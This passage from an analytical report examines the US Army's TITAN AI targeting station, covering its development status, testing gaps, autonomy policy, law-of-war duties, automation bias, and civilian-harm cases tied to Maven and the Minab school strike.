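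Alan Shark of George Mason University said that Army sensor data had often been unlabeled, dirty or locked in separate systems, which makes it hard to train and test models. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a modular design does not prevent failures that arise when the parts work together. For instance, a new detector might pass its own tests but give higher scores than the old one. If the fusion software kept its old cutoff, the analyst would receive many more false alerts even though neither component was faulty.

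Linchpin's status in 2026 is unclear. When the US Army gave its *Project Linchpin* (2024) briefing, the program had entered the planning phase of the Pentagon's process for buying software, and the Army expected full funding in 2026. But in October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, who had recently taken over the office behind Linchpin and TITAN, said Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as AI and machine-learning tools. He did not expect the Army to give up the capability. Minadeo (2025), in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*, reported that the Army would also consolidate Linchpin under Next Generation Command and Control.

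There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the change is complete. In January 2026 the Army described another effort, Project ARIA, that would also create ways to deliver AI models to tactical units (Song 2026, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*). The work most likely continues under other names and managers.

It is also unclear how many of TITAN's current models came through Linchpin. Palantir's 2024 agreement covered integrating new technologies, which Col. Anderson told Defense Daily included AI models, so the company may have supplied some models itself or brought them in from others. If the models in the delivered stations are closely tied to Palantir's software, replacing them will be harder than the plan for Linchpin suggests.

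### Capstone 6

The Army tried TITAN on a large scale at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The exercise ran from July 17 to 29, 2026, according to the US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Its main purpose was to test Next Generation Command and Control with a whole division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers, against an opposing force.

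Officials told Lawrence that TITAN's AI had fused geospatial and signals intelligence and that this made targeting more accurate. They gave no measurement or point of comparison. Fusion may have improved the coordinates, reduced the number of false targets, or both.

The Army also spread different versions of TITAN across the training area and connected them through Lattice, Anduril's software for sharing data between machines. Together, the stations covered more targets than they could separately. Col. Jonathan Lipscomb, TITAN's project manager, said the targets reached the units, which could nominate and act on them. His account is good evidence that the connection worked, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

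Lattice is one part of what the U.S. Army calls an "edge-to-cloud data mesh", which also uses Palantir's Foundry software and tools from a third company, Raft, that convert data between formats. In a mesh, data can usually take several paths, so losing one computer or radio need not cut off everyone else. One station could share a satellite image with another whose ground sensor had picked up a signal from the same place.

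Sharing data can also break the independence assumption. If two stations receive the same satellite image and each reports a launcher, the network may count two separate sightings and raise its confidence without any new evidence. Engineers usually prevent this by attaching a record of the original sensor and time to each report. In their account of Capstone 6, officials did not explain how the network handled repeated reports.

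Lipscomb was vague about what needed improvement. He told Lawrence that some of it might concern tactics, techniques and procedures, and he mentioned "technicalities" without explaining them. He also asked how the Army could "change culture" so that units would accept and process what the technology gave them. This suggests that some units hesitated to use TITAN's nominations or had no settled procedure for handling them. The cause could be a training problem, or sensible caution about a machine whose error rate the soldiers did not know.

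### What auditors found about the network

*Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines Next Generation Command and Control. The program has four layers: applications for users, shared data, computing equipment, and the radios and satellite links that move information. GAO approved of how the Army collects soldiers' feedback and adjusts the design, but criticized the plan for extending the network across the Army.

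The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps, the larger formations that command divisions, by the end of fiscal 2032. But it has no schedule showing which units will receive the network each year after fiscal 2027, and no estimate of the program's full cost. GAO counted about $3.3 billion in requests for fiscal 2026, and Army officials estimate that the equipment for one division costs more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps, although the cost per division will vary by type. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce a detailed schedule and a preliminary estimate of the full cost.

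Army testers evaluated an exercise in January and February 2026. According to GAO's summary of their report, the network's communications links were resilient and effective, but the exercise had not fully stressed them. The testers planned further work on data translation, security weaknesses and how the data layer performs when an enemy disrupts communications. According to the U.S. Army, a May exercise then included cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats.

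The division that took part in the sharing at Capstone 6 was among the first to receive the new network. A TITAN station in a less well-equipped division could still use its own radios and satellite links, but might not share targets as easily. A delay to the network could therefore make TITANs less useful even if they arrive on time.

### No public test of TITAN's accuracy

TITAN is missing from the main public reviews of Pentagon programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) individually assesses 12 Army programs, including a reconnaissance aircraft and the Precision Strike Missile, but not TITAN. GAO chooses programs partly by cost, and TITAN is cheap by the Pentagon's standards. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists 28 Army programs in its contents, and TITAN isn't among them. That report covers the year before the production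 decision, so a later edition could still include TITAN.

GAO's wider findings give some reason for a review. Of 40 programs that entered the same fast-track system between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered. TITAN's designers were still developing its AI and multi-link antenna in 2021, and work on the antenna continued in the fiscal 2026 budget, according to HigherGov. This doesn't show that TITAN works badly, and the Army built and tried several versions before ordering more.

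The Army has also run cybersecurity assessments and environmental tests on the station, according to HigherGov. Those can show whether the equipment resists hackers and survives heat or rough roads, but not how often the software mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher.

There are no public error rates for TITAN's target recognition, its fused reports or the nominations that analysts approve. A single accuracy figure would not be enough. In the invented example, the detector classified about 98% of all objects correctly but still gave the analyst ten false alerts for every real launcher. Testers would need to report how many real targets the station missed and how many false ones it proposed, with separate results for decoys, radio silence and unfamiliar terrain.

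## The dispute over AI in the targeting chain

No error rates for TITAN are public, so the Army's main assurance is that a person checks the software's work. In August 2026, Maj. Barnes described that check in two ways that don't quite match, as a human "on the loop" and as an analyst who approves every target. Lawrence called "on the loop" a euphemism.

### What happens when the analyst does nothing

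With a human in the loop, a target moves forward only after someone has reviewed it, while with a human on the loop, it moves forward unless someone stops it. Suppose the software recommends 25 targets in an hour and the analyst has time to check 15. The other ten wait if the analyst is in the loop, and some real launchers may escape. If the analyst is on the loop, all ten move forward unchecked, including any farm trucks the software mistook for launchers.

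A human who approves every target is in the loop, so Barnes may have used the wrong term. He was also talking only about target nominations, and a commander still decides whether to strike.

The choice of words matters because customers can sometimes change the degree of automation. In May 2026 Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in Britain, told the defense publisher Janes that the company's platform keeps a human in the loop but is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". Janes understood that once a person approves a target, the software can make the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. The platform is the basis of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to Maven, a Pentagon AI program, separate from TITAN, for analyzing intelligence and supporting targeting.

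### A weapons policy that stops short of TITAN

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current published version dates from 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they reach units.

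As quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. TITAN does not engage targets, and the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so on a plain reading the directive does not cover TITAN.

A lawyer could argue that a missile battery and the station that sends it targeting data form a single weapon system. This argument is weak, since the battery can also fire at targets from other sources. If the argument succeeded, the directive's testing rules would apply, but TITAN would probably still not need the senior review, because weapons that engage only targets a person has selected are exempt.

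The directive also repeats the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, whose wording covers all of the department's AI and so seems to include TITAN. The principles call for auditable methods and for testing throughout a system's life, but set no maximum error rate or minimum time for review.

CSIS wants to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs force. Even that definition would not cover TITAN as the Army describes it, because an analyst and a commander each make a decision before anything fires. It would cover TITAN if the Army connected the station to weapons and removed both decisions. Doing so could mean changing procedure more than equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of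 doctrine and policy.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order will speed up AI adoption while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, the kind of output TITAN produces. Gallego (2026) also asked who would be responsible for reducing civilian harm from such systems. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement.

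Congress may write some of the rules itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. It would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, and it would create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang calls final passage of the Senate rules uncertain.

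The Senate's record-keeping rule would be the most useful for TITAN if the final law covers systems that only propose targets. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use the records to find out whether the software mislabeled the object, the analyst overlooked a warning or the commander had other information.

### What the law requires of a strike

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models must accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Liang. This makes the law of war more important, which governs a strike whether a person or a program first proposed the target. Its main duties are distinction, proportionality and precaution.

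Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Before firing at the launcher in the orchard, the commander needs good grounds to believe it is a launcher and not a farm truck. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If a family lives beside the orchard, the commander must weigh the danger to them against what the launcher could do.

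Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify the target and limit the harm. The commander might ask for another image, choose a smaller warhead or wait until the launcher has moved away from the house. The attackers must also call off the strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

TITAN's recognition software helps mainly with distinction. The Army has not said that the software estimates how many civilians are nearby. Even an accurate count would not settle whether an attack is proportionate, since someone must still judge the value of destroying the launcher. The people who plan and order the attack bear these duties, but they may know little about the target beyond what is in the nomination.

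### The case for AI, and what happened in Somalia

Supporters first point to the amount of data. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army TITAN and MSS to Complement Each Other*, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the number of sites the Pentagon can sense in a given fight had grown from thousands to millions. At one minute per site, an analyst working day and night would need almost two years to look at a million of them. Without AI, people would never look at most of the data. Critics who want a person to examine everything have to explain where the Pentagon would get enough analysts.

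They also argue that delay can kill people, because a launcher that escapes can fire again, perhaps at a city. Sankar has cited the US war with Iran, which began in February 2026, as evidence of what faster targeting can do. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, he credited technology and skilled service members with 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, and said the daily rate was more than twice that of earlier conflicts on this scale. That is good evidence that the military could strike quickly, but it doesn't measure how many strikes hit the right target.

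Supporters also say that AI can spare civilians by distinguishing targets better and so reducing unintended damage, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir made civilian protection a focus of its sales pitch in November 2026. The idea is plausible because software can put schools and hospitals on the same map as a proposed target, and more precise coordinates may allow a smaller warhead. Analysts who spend less time sorting images could also spend more time checking who lives nearby.

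Palantir had political reasons to emphasize this argument. Yildirim (2026), in *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*, reported that the company had hired former senator Jon Tester as an adviser. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress and were preparing to investigate its government contracts. The argument may still be true, but it needs evidence, ideally a comparison of civilian harm in similar strikes with and without the software.

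The closest public evidence weighs against Palantir's argument. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined US strikes in Somalia, where special forces began using Maven's recognition software in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased when the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

The increase doesn't show that Maven caused the harm. The military has not disclosed how many of its strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose over the next two years. More strikes under looser rules could harm more civilians even if the software made each strike a little safer. The software was also an early version, nearly nine years older than what the Pentagon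 uses now. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt a general promise that AI protects civilians, but only weak evidence that AI endangers them.

An October 2019 strike in Syria shows more clearly how things can go wrong. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

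The strike had a human in the loop. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and a person wrongly treated it as a threat. A better detector would not have helped, because nobody in the targeting chain knew who was inside.

### Whether approval is a real check

Critics argue that a person can approve every target and still have little control over the decisions. On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was expert opinion rather than a measurement of how analysts behave.

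Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review each decision. Sankar's figure of 2,000 strikes in 48 hours averages one every 86 seconds, which shows how quickly approvals can accumulate. It doesn't measure the time anyone spent on a target, since many teams work at once and planners choose some targets long before a war.

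Supporters can rightly answer that automation saves time that commanders could spend checking targets. But somebody has to require those checks, because a commander under pressure will be tempted to use the time for more strikes. One sensible rule would be to require a longer check when a launcher is near houses than when it is alone in a desert.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and giving analysts more time will not necessarily prevent it. The software is usually right, so agreeing with it becomes a habit. If ten of the recommended targets are false, an alert analyst might catch nine, while one who has learned to trust the software might catch only five. The procedure would look the same in both cases, because a person would have approved every target.

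A trained soldier's approval may fail to stop a machine's error, as an incident during the invasion of Iraq shows. In March 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defense system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that its training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The classification was only one of several causes, and a crew that believes a missile is coming has less time than an analyst looking for launchers 150 kilometers away.

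Experiments suggest that experience with AI affects how much people trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those who knew almost nothing tended to distrust AI. The bias leveled off among people with the most knowledge. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for intelligence analysts. Still, the results are a reason to train analysts thoroughly, because a short introduction might make them trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

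The Army could also measure the problem by inserting known false targets into an exercise and counting how many the analysts approve. It could then repeat the test with tired analysts and a heavier workload. A related provision in the draft Senate bill would make the Pentagon study how using AI affects essential military skills.

### Old data and the Minab school

Even a careful analyst can approve a bad target if the underlying records are wrong. On February 28, 2026, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to the Arms Control Association. International Business Times put the toll at more than 165.

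The school had once been part of a military base. According to the Arms Control Association, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. The Association also says the site had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but it calls AI's role unclear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". International Business Times reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven or related tools had contributed, and no published finding seems to settle the question.

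These accounts may be compatible. People could have failed to update the map years ago, and software could then have copied the old label onto a new list. In that case, AI did not make the original mistake, but it may have contributed to a missile strike based on it by making a long list quick to produce and hard to check.

Supporters can reasonably reply that AI could compare every old record with recent images and flag a military building that now has a playground. But a program that only speeds up the use of existing records would spread their errors faster. The Pentagon would have to build and test software to make the comparison, and require planners to wait for its results.

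### Who answers for a mistake

Critics fear that after a mistaken strike, each party will have acted reasonably and nobody will be responsible. The commander can cite the analyst's approval, the analyst can cite the software's high score, and the company can say that people made the decision.

The Army says that the commander decides, and the law does not excuse a commander just because a computer made the suggestion. However, legal blame usually depends on what the commander knew or should have known. A commander who acts on a false target nomination that came with no sign of uncertainty may have done nothing wrong.

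Official standards give little guidance on this. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American phrase about human judgment with Britain's "meaningful human control" and NATO's "clear human responsibility". None of these phrases specifies how long an analyst should look at an image or when to refuse. Clearer rules would name the person who must check each fact, such as the age of the image or the presence of civilians, and require a record of the answer, so that someone would be responsible for a missed check.

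### How far Maven's record applies to TITAN

Palantir supplies the software for both TITAN and the Maven Smart System, and both combine data from many sensors to propose targets. Sankar told Defense Daily that the two systems "absolutely complement each other". The companies and the Army have not said how much code or how many AI models the systems share.

Maven and TITAN also have different tasks. In Somalia and Syria, the military used Maven to look for people and ordinary vehicles, and a fighter's truck may look identical to a farmer's. The Army wants TITAN mainly to find equipment such as rocket launchers, which civilians don't own. That should make it easier to tell military targets from civilian ones, although decoys and unusual trucks would still cause mistakes. Launchers also move, so an outdated map is less likely to lead the Army to mistake something for a launcher than to mistake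 a civilian building for a military one. But an outdated map could still fail to show that the building next to a real launcher is now a school.

Maven's error rates, even if the Pentagon published them, would therefore be a poor guide to TITAN's. The evidence about people is more relevant, because TITAN's analysts will also approve a machine's suggestions under time pressure. They may do this better or worse than Maven's users, depending on their training, their workload and how clearly the screen shows the system's uncertainty.

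No public source appears to place TITAN in the war with Iran or in any other fighting. The Army keeps nine prototypes "for operational use", in GovCon Wire's words, but that does not mean they have been used in combat. When officials described TITAN's recent performance to Lawrence, their example was the exercise in California.
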